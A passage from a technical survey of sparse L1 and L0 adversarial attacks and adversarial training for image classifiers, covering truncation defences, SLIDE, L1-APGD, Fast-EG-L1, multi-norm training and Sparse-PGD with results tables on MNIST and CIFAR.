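Normal noise meets these conditions, as does any density of the form exp(polynomial) whose leading term has an even power and a negative coefficient. Under these conditions, the best error without an attacker tends to Φ̄(c√I). Truncation achieves the same error if lim sup log_d k < 1/2, and no classifier beats guessing in the limit if lim inf log_d k > 1/2.

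Pixel noise does not fit these conditions well. They require a density that is positive on the whole real line, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1. That limit also helps the defender, since one pixel can outweigh all the others only if its weight is enormous. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, a case that the 2021 paper leaves open for Gaussian data and the 2022 model excludes. The theory also assumes only two classes, each with a single mean, and a classifier that knows the distribution. A cat can appear anywhere in a picture, so the average cat image is of very little use to a classifier. Deep networks handle this by computing features in many layers, and none of these theorems covers how an attack passes through those layers.

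### Learning the weights from data

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows that a separate filter is unnecessary for Gaussian data with diagonal Σ, because choosing the weights to minimise the error under attack can give a vulnerable coordinate a weight of zero. With these weights, the truncated classifier tolerates nearly as large a budget as the best classifier of any kind, again for large d and up to logarithmic factors. When the distribution is unknown, adversarial training is the natural substitute for learning the weights.

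The 2024 paper asks whether weights learned this way also work on new data. For any distribution of inputs and labels, any k with 0 < k < d/2 and any number of training examples n > d + 1, Delgosha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error under attack exceeds that of the best truncated linear classifier by at most

c √( d log( en[C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)] / d ) / n ) + 5 √( 2 log(8/δ) / n )

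where c is now a universal constant, e is the base of natural logarithms and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The proof rests on the fact that the signs of finitely many ordinary inner products determine the sign of a truncated one: some establish the order of the products, and the others give the sign of each possible sum of d − 2k of them. The number of ways in which such a classifier can label n examples therefore grows only polynomially in n.

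The theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the fewest errors against a perfect attacker. Sorting gives the worst-case attack on one truncated sum, but finding those weights is still hard. The bound is also loose at ordinary problem sizes. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, d = 784 and k = 10, the first square root is about 1.1 before multiplication by c, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is also relative to the best truncated linear classifier, which may itself perform poorly on images.

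### Truncation inside a neural network

Beliaev and colleagues use truncation in the first layer of a network, before an attack can spread. Their MNIST network has five fully connected layers. Each of the 1,568 units in the first layer multiplies all 784 pixels by its own weights, drops the ten largest and ten smallest products, and adds the rest. A pixel that one unit drops may still count in another. For CIFAR-10, they applied truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, in a version they describe as heuristic.

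They trained the networks on clean images and adversarial examples from Sparse-RS, with k = 10 and 300 queries per image. They made new adversarial examples only every 25 epochs (passes through the training data). Truncation itself raised the time per epoch from about 0.5 to 30 seconds on MNIST and from about 14 to 33 seconds on CIFAR-10. They attribute much of the MNIST slowdown to unoptimised code.

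The table gives accuracy under Sparse-RS for networks with and without truncation, all of them adversarially trained:

| Network | Clean accuracy | k = 3, 300 queries | k = 3, 5,000 queries | k = 8, 300 queries | k = 8, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 85.9% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.7% | 64.5% | 39.7% | 52.9% | 26.4% |
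| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3% | 77.7% | 67.8% | 70.7% | 53.1% |

Truncation reduces clean accuracy by almost nothing beyond the loss from adversarial training, and it improves accuracy in every attacked column. But the threat model is unusual. Beliaev and colleagues wanted to defend against changes of any size, and by default their attacks could apparently push a pixel to 100 times the limit of the valid range. One such pixel can dominate the output of an ordinary first layer, which would explain the row of zeros. A defender could prevent this by clipping every input to the valid range.

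A second experiment used the Pointwise Attack, which adds random black and white dots until the network misclassifies the image, then restores as many pixels as it can while the error persists. With the extended range, the median number of changed pixels on MNIST was 1 for the ordinary network and 17 for the truncated one. The gap was much smaller with valid pixel values, at 13 and 21. On CIFAR-10 the gap was still large with valid values, at 3 and 17, although some of it may come from adversarial training if the ordinary network was trained without it.

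Neither attack was designed for truncation, and both only query the model. On MNIST with k = 8, accuracy under Sparse-RS also fell from 85.9% at 300 queries to 73.2% at 1,000 and 58.8% at 5,000, with no sign of levelling off, so the true robust accuracy is probably even lower.

Truncating the first layer does not bound an attack's effect on the final prediction, because each unit can still shift a little and later layers can add up many of these small shifts. Before adversarial training, the truncated MNIST network failed completely at k = 13, even with the truncation set to 13.

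An adaptive attacker could look for pixels whose products are large in many units at once, instead of relying on random search to find them. A gradient-based attack would need more care, because a product that a unit has dropped has no gradient in that unit, so an attack that starts from extreme colours could stall. The attacker could get around this by replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one when computing gradients, much as He and colleagues got around colour rounding.

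## Adversarial training against L1 attacks

The truncated networks of Beliaev and colleagues got part of their robustness from adversarial training, which also works on an unmodified network. Adversarial training needs an attack that is strong and takes little compute. Researchers needed several attempts to build one for L1 budgets, and networks trained with the earlier versions often had almost no real robustness.

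### One coordinate at a time, and SLIDE

Under an L∞ or L2 limit, each step of projected gradient descent changes every coordinate. Under an L1 limit, a change of a given size counts equally toward the limit in any coordinate, so the whole step goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that changing one coordinate per step is inefficient, because computing each gradient takes a full forward and backward pass through the network. Ten steps on a CIFAR-10 image can change at most ten of its 3,072 coordinates.

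Their alternative, Sparse L1 Descent or SLIDE, updates a chosen share of the coordinates at once:

1. Compute the gradient, ignoring any coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 and that the attack would push further out.
2. Select the coordinates with the largest gradients in absolute value, for example the top 1%.
3. Move all of them by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the total change back onto the L1 ball.

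The projection in the last step subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. It uses the λ that makes the sizes of the remaining changes add up to the budget.

On undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than the one-coordinate attack did when the share of coordinates updated at each step was well chosen. It was also nearly as effective as EAD, which is slower because its optimisation takes more computation.

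### Respecting the valid pixel range

SLIDE projects onto the L1 ball alone, then clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein showed that this leaves much of the perturbation budget unused. Their attack, L1-APGD, projects onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range.

Three grey pixels might, for example, have values (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), with a gradient of (3, 2, 1) and an L1 budget of 1.5. The naive steepest step adds all 1.5 to the first pixel, which takes it to 2.4. Clipping then reduces it to 1.0, so the pixel moves by only 0.1 and the predicted gain in loss is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A step that respects the valid range can raise the pixels by at most 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. It raises each one as far as it can, in order of gradient size, until the budget runs out. These increases total 1.4, which is within the budget, so all three pixels become white and the predicted gain is 0.3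 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.1.

The projection has the same problem. Suppose that a few steps have taken the same image to (2.4, 1.1, 0.5), which corresponds to changes of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 2.4, which is over the budget. The ordinary L1 projection subtracts 0.3 from each and leaves 1.2, 0.3 and 0. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, so the attack uses only 0.4 of its budget of 1.5. The exact projection finds the nearest point that satisfies both limits. It changes pixel i by

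max{ 0, min( |uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ ) }

where u is the point to project, x is the clean image and γᵢ is the room left for pixel i in that direction. The amount λ is zero if the changes already fit the budget once γᵢ has capped them. In the example they do, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, so the projection only cuts the first two pixels back to white and leaves the third alone. The attack now uses 0.9 of the budget, and its predicted gain rises from 0.9 to 1.6.

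Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never ends up further from the clean image in L1 distance than the exact projection, and that it ends up strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. The attack therefore cannot reach part of the allowed set. In their simulations, this shortfall was largest for steps that change fewer than 50 coordinates, and SLIDE changes 31 at its usual setting of 1%. The exact projection takes about as long to compute, since both methods mainly involve sorting the coordinates.

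An attack can take correct steps and still be weak. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes a Frank-Wolfe attack that also fills coordinates to their limits in order of gradient size. Frank-Wolfe methods move part of the way towards the best point that the gradient predicts, by a fraction that shrinks at every iteration. Tramèr and Boneh found that an attack of this type did worse than SLIDE. They suspected that the shrinking steps gave the first few moves too much influence, which can trap the attack at a poor solution.

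L1-APGD doesn't use the exact steepest step either, because changing only about 25 coordinates per step is too slow for an attack with few iterations. It uses the same form of step as SLIDE but adapts the share of coordinates it changes. It starts with a fifth of them, or about 614. At regular checkpoints, it resets the number to the count of coordinates changed in the best attack so far, divided by 1.5. Early steps therefore change many coordinates, and later steps refine a few.

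The step size starts at the full budget ε. If the share of coordinates has fallen by less than 5% since the last checkpoint, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best image found. A stronger version for testing spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε and the next 30% in one of radius 2ε. After each of these stages, it projects the result onto the next smaller ball.

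Croce and Hein ran these attacks for 100 iterations on twelve CIFAR-10 models at ε = 12. One model trained against L2 attacks still classified 32.3% of images correctly under SLIDE and 27.1% under L1-APGD. L1-APGD was also stronger than SLIDE on every other model except one whose defence was known to mask gradients. Of the five shares they tried for SLIDE, 1% worked best on most models, but 3% worked best on three.

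### Catastrophic overfitting with a multi-step attack

Under L1, catastrophic overfitting can occur even when training with multi-step attacks. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 12 with ten-step SLIDE, updating 1% of the coordinates at each step. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and a 100-step L1-APGD attack. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell close to zero, while it remained very robust to SLIDE. The collapse occurred on both training and test images, so the network had learned to resist one type of attack rather than just memorising its training set.

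Croce and Hein cite a similar result from Maini, Wong and Kolter, whose network trained with an L1 gradient attack had robust accuracy below 8% at the same budget. Tramèr and Boneh also found that SLIDE led to overfitting when the share of coordinates it updated was fixed. They then drew the share at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20%, and doubled the iterations from 10 to 20 because 10 did not give a strong attack.

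Updating 5% of the coordinates prevented the collapse in Croce and Hein's experiments, but robust accuracy was only about 50%, which they attribute to SLIDE being a weaker attack at that setting. Training with ten steps of L1-APGD produced a network with 87.1% clean accuracy and 59.7% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is the worst case over five types of attack other than L1-APGD.

They had no final explanation for the difference, but hypothesised that it comes from how much the sparsity of the changes varies during training. With SLIDE's settings in their tests, each step moves 31 coordinates by about 0.1, so the training images all contain changes of similar sparsity and the network is never trained on the rest of the L1 ball. L1-APGD varies the sparsity from image to image and from step to step. The training version starts with 5% of the coordinates and, because it runs for only ten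 steps, has a checkpoint after every step.

The stable network still shows slight signs of overfitting to the attack it trained on. Its robust accuracy is 60.3% under L1 AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes L1-APGD, but 0.6 points lower in the worst case over the other attacks. On most of the models Croce and Hein tested, the ensemble matched or beat those attacks.

### Fast-EG-L1 and a training step under L2 geometry

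Training with ten attack steps is several times slower than training with one. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a single-step method that doesn't collapse. They trace the instability to updating only the coordinates with the largest gradients, as SLIDE and L1-APGD do. This strongly favours sparse changes, so the network overfits to them and becomes vulnerable to attacks that spread the same budget over more coordinates.

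Their method, Fast-EG-L1, takes its step under Euclidean geometry and uses L1 only for the projection:

Δ ← Π( Δ + α ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ ), with α = √ε

Here Δ is the change to the image, ∇L is the gradient and Π is the projection onto an L1 ball. Every coordinate first moves in proportion to its gradient, and the projection then cancels the smallest changes. Jiang and colleagues also gave the attack a larger budget in training than in testing, settling on double for all their datasets.

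As a rough calculation, if the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution and the attack starts from the clean image, then at ε = 12 on CIFAR-10, projecting onto a ball of radius 12 leaves about 430 coordinates changed, and a radius of 24 leaves about 770. One step of SLIDE at 1% changes 31. Real gradients are usually more concentrated than a normal distribution, so the true numbers are probably lower, but both the Euclidean step and the larger budget make the changes denser.

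The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time for some of the methods that Jiang and colleagues compared. FGSM-RS takes one step from a random starting point. NuAT also takes one step and adds a penalty that keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 | Hours, CIFAR-10 | Hours, CIFAR-100 | Hours, ImageNet-100 |
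|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 55.77% | 42.18% | – | 2.58 | 2.58 | – |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% | 33.23% | 36.64% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 22.12 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 36.46% | 45.82% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 29.18 |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.27% | 38.03% | 46.74% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 22.11 |

Fast-EG-L1 was the most robust of the single-step methods on all three datasets. It took about a quarter of the time of L1-APGD, but its robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and about 4 points lower on CIFAR-100. It was only one to two points more robust than NuAT, but NuAT took 30 to 60% longer.

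Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 depends on the enlarged budget. Jiang and colleagues varied the training budget while always testing at ε = 12:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 18 | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 24 | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 30 | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 36 | 70.05% | 48.10% |

With a training budget of 12, the Euclidean step did little better than FGSM-RS. A larger training budget normally lowers clean accuracy, as it does from the second row onwards, but clean accuracy rises by almost nine points between the first row and the second. Training at the smaller budget may have been unstable, in which case the Euclidean step alone does not prevent instability. Above 18, the exact budget matters little, so it does not need careful tuning.

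The diagnosis fits most of the other evidence. SLIDE became stable when Croce and Hein made its steps denser, and Tramèr and Boneh's random shares included steps much denser than a fixed 1%. The same evidence also fits Croce and Hein's hypothesis about a lack of variety, because none of these experiments separates the two explanations. Training with equally sparse but more varied changes, or with dense changes of constant sparsity, would help distinguish them. The problem is milder for L1 than for L0, where Zhong and colleagues find an even rougher loss surface.

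### Training against several norms

A network trained against one kind of attack often fails against another. Tramèr and Boneh show with a simple example that this can be unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₀, equals y with some fixed probability and −y otherwise. The other d features each have mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d. Each of these is only weakly informative about the label, but together they are highly informative.

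An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can reverse x₀ and leave the other features unchanged. An L∞ attack with a limit of 2η can make all the faint features point to the opposite label, but it hardly moves x₀. Examples with label +1 after the L∞ attack therefore have the same distribution as examples with label −1 after the L1 attack, with x₀ distributed as it is for +1 and the faint features as they are for −1. No classifier can tell these two cases apart, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error of at least 1/2, so none does better than one that ignores the input.

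On real images, which are less extreme, the conflict lowers accuracy by a few points. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on several attacks. The maximum strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the perturbed version with the highest loss. The average strategy trains on all the perturbed versions. Both take time in proportion to the number of attacks. The table gives their results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with an L1 budget of about 7.8 (2000/255) and an L∞ limit of 4/255. The last column counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under both kinds of attack.

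| Trained against | Clean | L1 | L∞ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0% | 16.4% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Both, maximum | 91.2% | 62.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |

Adding L∞ attacks to the training lowered L1 accuracy by about four to five points. Training on L1 attacks alone also gave considerable protection against L∞ attacks, while L∞ training gave very little against L1 attacks. The two jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the shortfall on test images comes from poor generalisation. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise more because they do not learn features that resist both attacks.

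On MNIST, joint training against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks performed badly. At an L1 budget of 10, the network trained only against L1 kept 78.5% accuracy, while the jointly trained networks kept 62.6% with the maximum strategy and 53.9% with the average strategy. The better of these two classified only 52.4% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack.

Gradient masking was partly responsible. Training against L∞ attacks with a limit of 0.3 gives the network first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attack cannot raise them past this threshold. An L1 attack could, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so a gradient-based attack cannot use it to find which pixels to raise. An L∞-trained network kept 66.9% accuracy against SLIDE, which is gradient-based, but only 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack, which uses no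 gradients. The jointly trained networks learned the same thresholds, so their loss against gradient-based L1 attacks looked better than it was.

Training against several norms used to be the best way of obtaining L1 robustness, because training against L1 alone kept collapsing. Croce and Hein's evaluation with L1 AutoAttack at ε = 12 shows how this changed once training could use L1-APGD:

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | L1 robust accuracy |
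|---|---|---|
| Trained with L1-APGD | 87.1% | 60.3% |
| Several norms, Madaan and colleagues | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Several norms, average loss, Maini and colleagues | 84.6% | 46.8% |
| Several norms, steepest step, Maini and colleagues | 82.1% | 46.5% |
| L2 only, Engstrom and colleagues | 91.5% | 26.9% |
| L∞ only, Engstrom and colleagues | 88.7% | 4.9% |

Multi steepest descent, the steepest-step method, tries one step for each norm at every attack iteration and keeps the most damaging one. The models differ in architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training norm, but the L1-APGD network and the two from Maini and colleagues are all PreAct ResNet-18s. The comparison may also overstate how much training against several norms reduces L1 robustness, since the older models were trained with weaker L1 attacks. Maini and colleagues had reported L1 accuracies of 54.0% and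 53.0% for their two networks.

Much of the later work on robustness to several norms tries to reduce the computation needed for training. *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of Lp Threat Models*, a workshop paper, criticises existing methods for relying on multi-step attacks. One way to save time is to start from a network that already resists L∞ attacks and fine-tune it against several norms for a few epochs, which can perform nearly as well as training from scratch.

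Another way to reduce computation is to leave out L2 attacks. For a linear classifier with weights w, an L1 attack can lower the score by at most ε₁ max|wᵢ|, an L∞ attack by ε∞ Σ|wᵢ| and an L2 attack by ε₂‖w‖₂. Because ‖w‖₂² is at most max|wᵢ| times Σ|wᵢ|, the L2 attack can't lower the score more than the stronger of the other two if ε₂ ≤ √(ε₁ε∞). With the common budgets of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞, this condition holds for L2 budgets up to 0.61, slightly above the usual 0.5. Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), a fine-tuning method, therefore trains only on L1 and L∞ attacks. The argument is exact only where the network behaves linearly around the image.

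Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who spends a fraction β of the L1 budget and 1 − β of the L∞ budget on the same image. A linear classifier that resists each full attack also resists every such mixture. Their maximum-strategy network on CIFAR-10 scored 58.0% against the mixed attack and 61.1% against the separate ones, so it behaved almost like a linear classifier.

Work from 2025 and 2026 continues in this direction, with less attention to L1 alone. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which compares optimisers for robust training, samples one norm per batch and runs ten steps of APGD for that norm, so adding a norm does not increase the number of attacks per batch. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to a multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh, which is unrelated to Fast-EG-L1. It claims the best accuracy to date against L1,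 L2 and L∞ together in two settings, both with an L1 budget of 12. The L2 budget in both settings is too large for the linear argument to cover.

Papers use the word "union" differently. *S2O* uses it for the share of images classified correctly under all three kinds of attack, which is at most the accuracy under L1 alone. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of the accuracies under L∞ and L2, which does not include L1.

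### The best L1 results

Croce and Hein's 2021 result is still the strongest well-documented one on CIFAR-10, with 59.7% robust accuracy at an L1 budget of 12. The same network reaches 70.6% at a budget of 8. Newer methods may well have done better, since a model's L1 accuracy is at least as high as its union score, but union scores alone cannot establish a new L1 record. Small differences in this range mean little, because Croce and Hein tested on 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Jiang and colleagues obtained only 55.77% when they trained with the same attack.

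Results on larger and harder datasets are difficult to compare because the budgets differ. The 42.18% in the earlier table for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is for a budget of 6. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Fast-EG-L1 reached 46.74% at a budget of 72. On the full ImageNet, Croce and Hein tested a network trained only against L2 attacks, and it scored 56.6% on clean images and 40.5% at an L1 budget of 60. An ImageNet image of the usual size has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so a budget of 60 allows about a tenth as much change per coordinate as a budget of 12 does on CIFAR-10.

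## Adversarial training against L0 attacks

L0 adversarial training needs an attack that can find damaging pixels and colours in only a few steps per image. Changing a few pixels can affect many of a network's hidden units. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein compared a CIFAR-10 network's internal values on clean and attacked images. The attacks changed 0.21% of the input coordinates on average, or about two pixels, but altered 19.45% of the units in the last hidden layer.

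### Training on PGD0

The same paper reported the first attempt at L0 adversarial training. It used PGD0, the projected gradient attack that takes a gradient step on the whole image and then restores all but k pixels. On CIFAR-10, each training attack ran for ten steps with k = 20.

Croce and Hein tested the trained network on 500 images with CornerSearch, an attack that tries every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours and then randomly combines the most damaging single-pixel changes. At k = 10, the PGD0-trained network kept 46.0% accuracy, compared with 13.8% for a network trained against L2 attacks and 2.2% for an undefended one. Clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.3%.

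These results did not hold up under stronger attacks. Zhong and Liu trained new networks on PGD0 and tested them at k = 20 with Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which runs two versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The network with ordinary adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 56.0% under PGD0 but 2.4% under sAA. The one trained with the TRADES loss fell from 61.1% to 4.5%, so both networks had mostly learned to resist the attack they were trained on.

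PGD0 is weak because its projection usually erases small steps on new pixels. Suppose that k = 1 and that, of two black pixels A and B, the attack has already raised A to 0.8. If the gradient at B is now twice as large as at A, a small step raises A to 0.9 and B to 0.2. The projection keeps the larger change and resets B to zero. B therefore starts every step from zero and never catches up with A.

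Larger steps would let B replace A. But once a step is much larger than the pixel range, the projection picks pixels almost entirely by their current gradients, which are poor predictors of the effect of a full pixel change. In training, PGD0 took fairly small steps, with a total movement of about 118 spread over 3,072 coordinates, or 0.04 per coordinate on average.

### How Sparse-PGD chooses pixels

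Sparse-PGD avoids the erasing by storing the colours and the choice of pixels separately. It writes the change to the image as

δ = p ⊙ m

where p holds a proposed change for every coordinate, m is a mask with a 1 at each selected pixel and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Every pixel has a proposed change, including the pixels that the mask currently hides.

A mask of zeros and ones can't move in small steps, so the attack also keeps a score for each pixel, a real number that gradient steps can raise or lower. It starts from random values of p and random scores, and then repeats these steps:

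1. Apply the change p ⊙ m to the image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the change.
2. Move the proposed changes by a fixed amount, 0.25, in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them so that the pixels stay between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust each score according to how much the loss would rise if the mask admitted more of that pixel's proposed change.
4. Set the mask to 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores.
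5. If the model still classifies the image correctly and the mask has not changed for three steps in a row, draw new random scores.

Step 3 needs an approximation because a slight change in the scores usually leaves the top k the same, which makes the true gradient of the mask zero almost everywhere. Sparse-PGD instead uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, at each score. The score then changes in proportion to the product of this slope, the gradient at the pixel and the pixel's proposed change.

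In the example, if pixels A and B have the same proposed change and similar scores, B's score rises about twice as fast as A's. No projection resets B's score, so B eventually overtakes A and enters the mask.

Step 2 has two versions. The "sparse gradient" updates proposed changes only at the k selected pixels, which refines the current attack. The "unprojected gradient" updates them everywhere, so that a pixel already has a harmful colour if the mask later selects it. This version weights the gradient by the sigmoid of the score instead of by the mask. Because the weights are positive and the step uses only the gradient's sign, every coordinate in effect moves by the same amount.

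Zhong and Liu measured what each part of the attack contributes, using the sparse gradient at k = 20 against a network trained with Fast-EG-L1:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate proposed changes and mask | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
| With random redrawing of the scores | 18.1% |

Separating colours from positions weakened the attack until the scores gave it a workable way to change positions. Redrawing the scores brought a further gain almost as large, so even with continuous scores the search often settles on a poor set of pixels. The step sizes matter much less, since varying either by a factor of 16 changed the result by at most three points.

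### Fitting the attack into training

Sparse-RS is a strong attack given thousands of queries, but Zhong and Liu found that training with it produced almost no robustness at the 20 steps that training allows. Sparse-PGD is much stronger with few steps. They run it for 20 steps on each batch of training images, with several changes to suit such a short attack.

They pick one of the two gradient versions at random for each batch. They wait until the mask has stayed the same for ten steps before redrawing the scores, because frequent redrawing leaves a 20-step attack little time to improve any one set of pixels. In their best setup, random selection gave 61.7% robust accuracy under sAA at k = 20, compared with 41.5% for the sparse gradient alone, 39.4% for the unprojected gradient alone, and 51.5% for switching between them every five epochs. Redrawing after three unchanged steps instead of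 ten reduced accuracy to 51.7%.

Another change is to train with a larger pixel budget than the one used in testing, as Fast-EG-L1 does for L1. The table shows the effect on robust accuracy at k = 20:

| Training budget in pixels | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under sAA | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

The best training budget, 120 pixels, covers almost 12% of a CIFAR-10 image. Such a large budget probably works best because a short attack chooses its pixels badly, and with 120 it has a better chance of including some that a 10,000-step attack would find. Zhong and colleagues give this explanation for single-step attacks, whose special problems are the subject of the next section.

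The attack also stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, which makes the training examples less extreme. Zhong and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training depends on this early stopping. Without it, 20-step training at a budget of 40 pixels suffered catastrophic overfitting, with much larger gradients, and training at 120 pixels diverged.

Zhong and Liu appear to have chosen these settings using the same measure they report as their main result, since 61.7% is the best entry in every comparison. This may inflate the result slightly, but it would not explain gaps of ten or twenty points.

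### TRADES, sAT and sTRADES

Zhong and Liu use Sparse-PGD in two training methods. The first, sAT, trains the network only on attacked images, with the usual cross-entropy loss. The second, sTRADES, changes the loss.

The loss comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

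robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary.

Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase the error that attacks add, and vice versa. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the input is a number between 0 and 1, the label alternates between neighbouring bands of width ε, and the attacker can move the input by up to ε. A classifier that follows the bands has no natural error, but the attacker can always move the input into a neighbouring band, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and attacks cannot increase it.

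TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. The version for many classes, as *SORA* (2026) sets it out, amounts to minimising

CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image x, y is the correct label and x′ is the attacked image. CE is the cross-entropy loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. A larger β puts more weight on robustness, and *SORA* uses the recommended value of 6 for CIFAR-10.

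The KL term penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image, without using the correct label. The other term trains the network to predict that label on the clean image. In sAT, by contrast, the network trains only on attacked images, so it has to learn the correct label from images in which up to 120 pixels have extreme colours.

The attack in the original TRADES maximises the KL term. In sTRADES, Sparse-PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss instead, as in sAT, and the KL term is used only to update the network. Maximising cross-entropy pushes the prediction away from the true label, whereas maximising the KL term pushes it away from the network's prediction on the clean input, even if that prediction was wrong.

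### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhong and Liu report that at k = 20, sAT has 36.2% accuracy under sAA and 84.5% on clean images, while sTRADES has 61.7% and 89.8%. In Zhang and colleagues' decomposition of robust error, sTRADES has a lower measured boundary error than sAT (28.1% against 48.3%) and a lower natural error (10.2% against 15.5%).

Unstable training is probably one cause of sAT's weaker results. Zhong and Liu describe its training as relatively unstable, and their network trained for k = 15 has a clean accuracy of only 80.9%, lower than their network for the harder case of k = 20. Zhong and colleagues list similar training times for the two methods on a single GPU, about five and a quarter hours for sAT and five and a half for sTRADES.

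The sTRADES network keeps 84.6% and 81.7% accuracy under the two versions of Sparse-PGD alone, but Sparse-RS lowers its accuracy to 61.8%. The gap is a sign of gradient masking, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* later confirmed in two networks trained with Sparse-PGD.

### Networks trained for other norms

Zhong and Liu ran the same tests on networks trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. The table gives a range of results if they tested several networks of one kind. They used different L0-trained networks for each k, and the clean accuracy column shows results for the k = 20 networks.

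| Trained against | Clean | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞, limit 8/255 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, budget 0.5 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1, budget 12 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| L0, PGD0 | 77.5–90.0% | 13.9–15.1% | 5.6–7.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| L0, sAT | 84.5% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
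| L0, sTRADES | 89.8% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

The order of the L∞, L2 and L1 rows follows from how much each kind of training lets one pixel change. Turning a mid-grey pixel black or white changes each channel by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit, so L∞ training never includes a similar change. This change also exceeds the L2 budget, but an L2 attack can put most of that budget into one pixel. L1 training, with a budget of 12, can turn eight mid-grey pixels black or white but not 20, which fits the steep fall from about 45% at k = 10 to 17% at k = 20.

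According to Zhong and Liu, the L1 networks lead because L1 attacks are relatively sparse and the L1 norm is the closest convex approximation to L0. The L2 networks' scores vary widely, partly because the networks differ in size and training data. At k = 20, the two larger ones score 10.2% and 14.1%, while the two smaller ones score 7.2% and 4.9%.

Training on PGD0 gives less protection than training on L1 attacks, and less than any of the L∞ or L2 networks in the table has, even though PGD0 can change pixels fully. The choice of pixels during training seems to matter at least as much as the size of the changes.

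The order is the same on CIFAR-100 at k = 10, where accuracy under attack is 6.1–11.6% for L∞ networks, 17.3–18.5% for L1 networks, 41.6% for sAT and 50.2% for sTRADES. The sTRADES network classifies 70.9% of clean images correctly, only 3.4 points below the undefended network.

### Larger images and traffic signs

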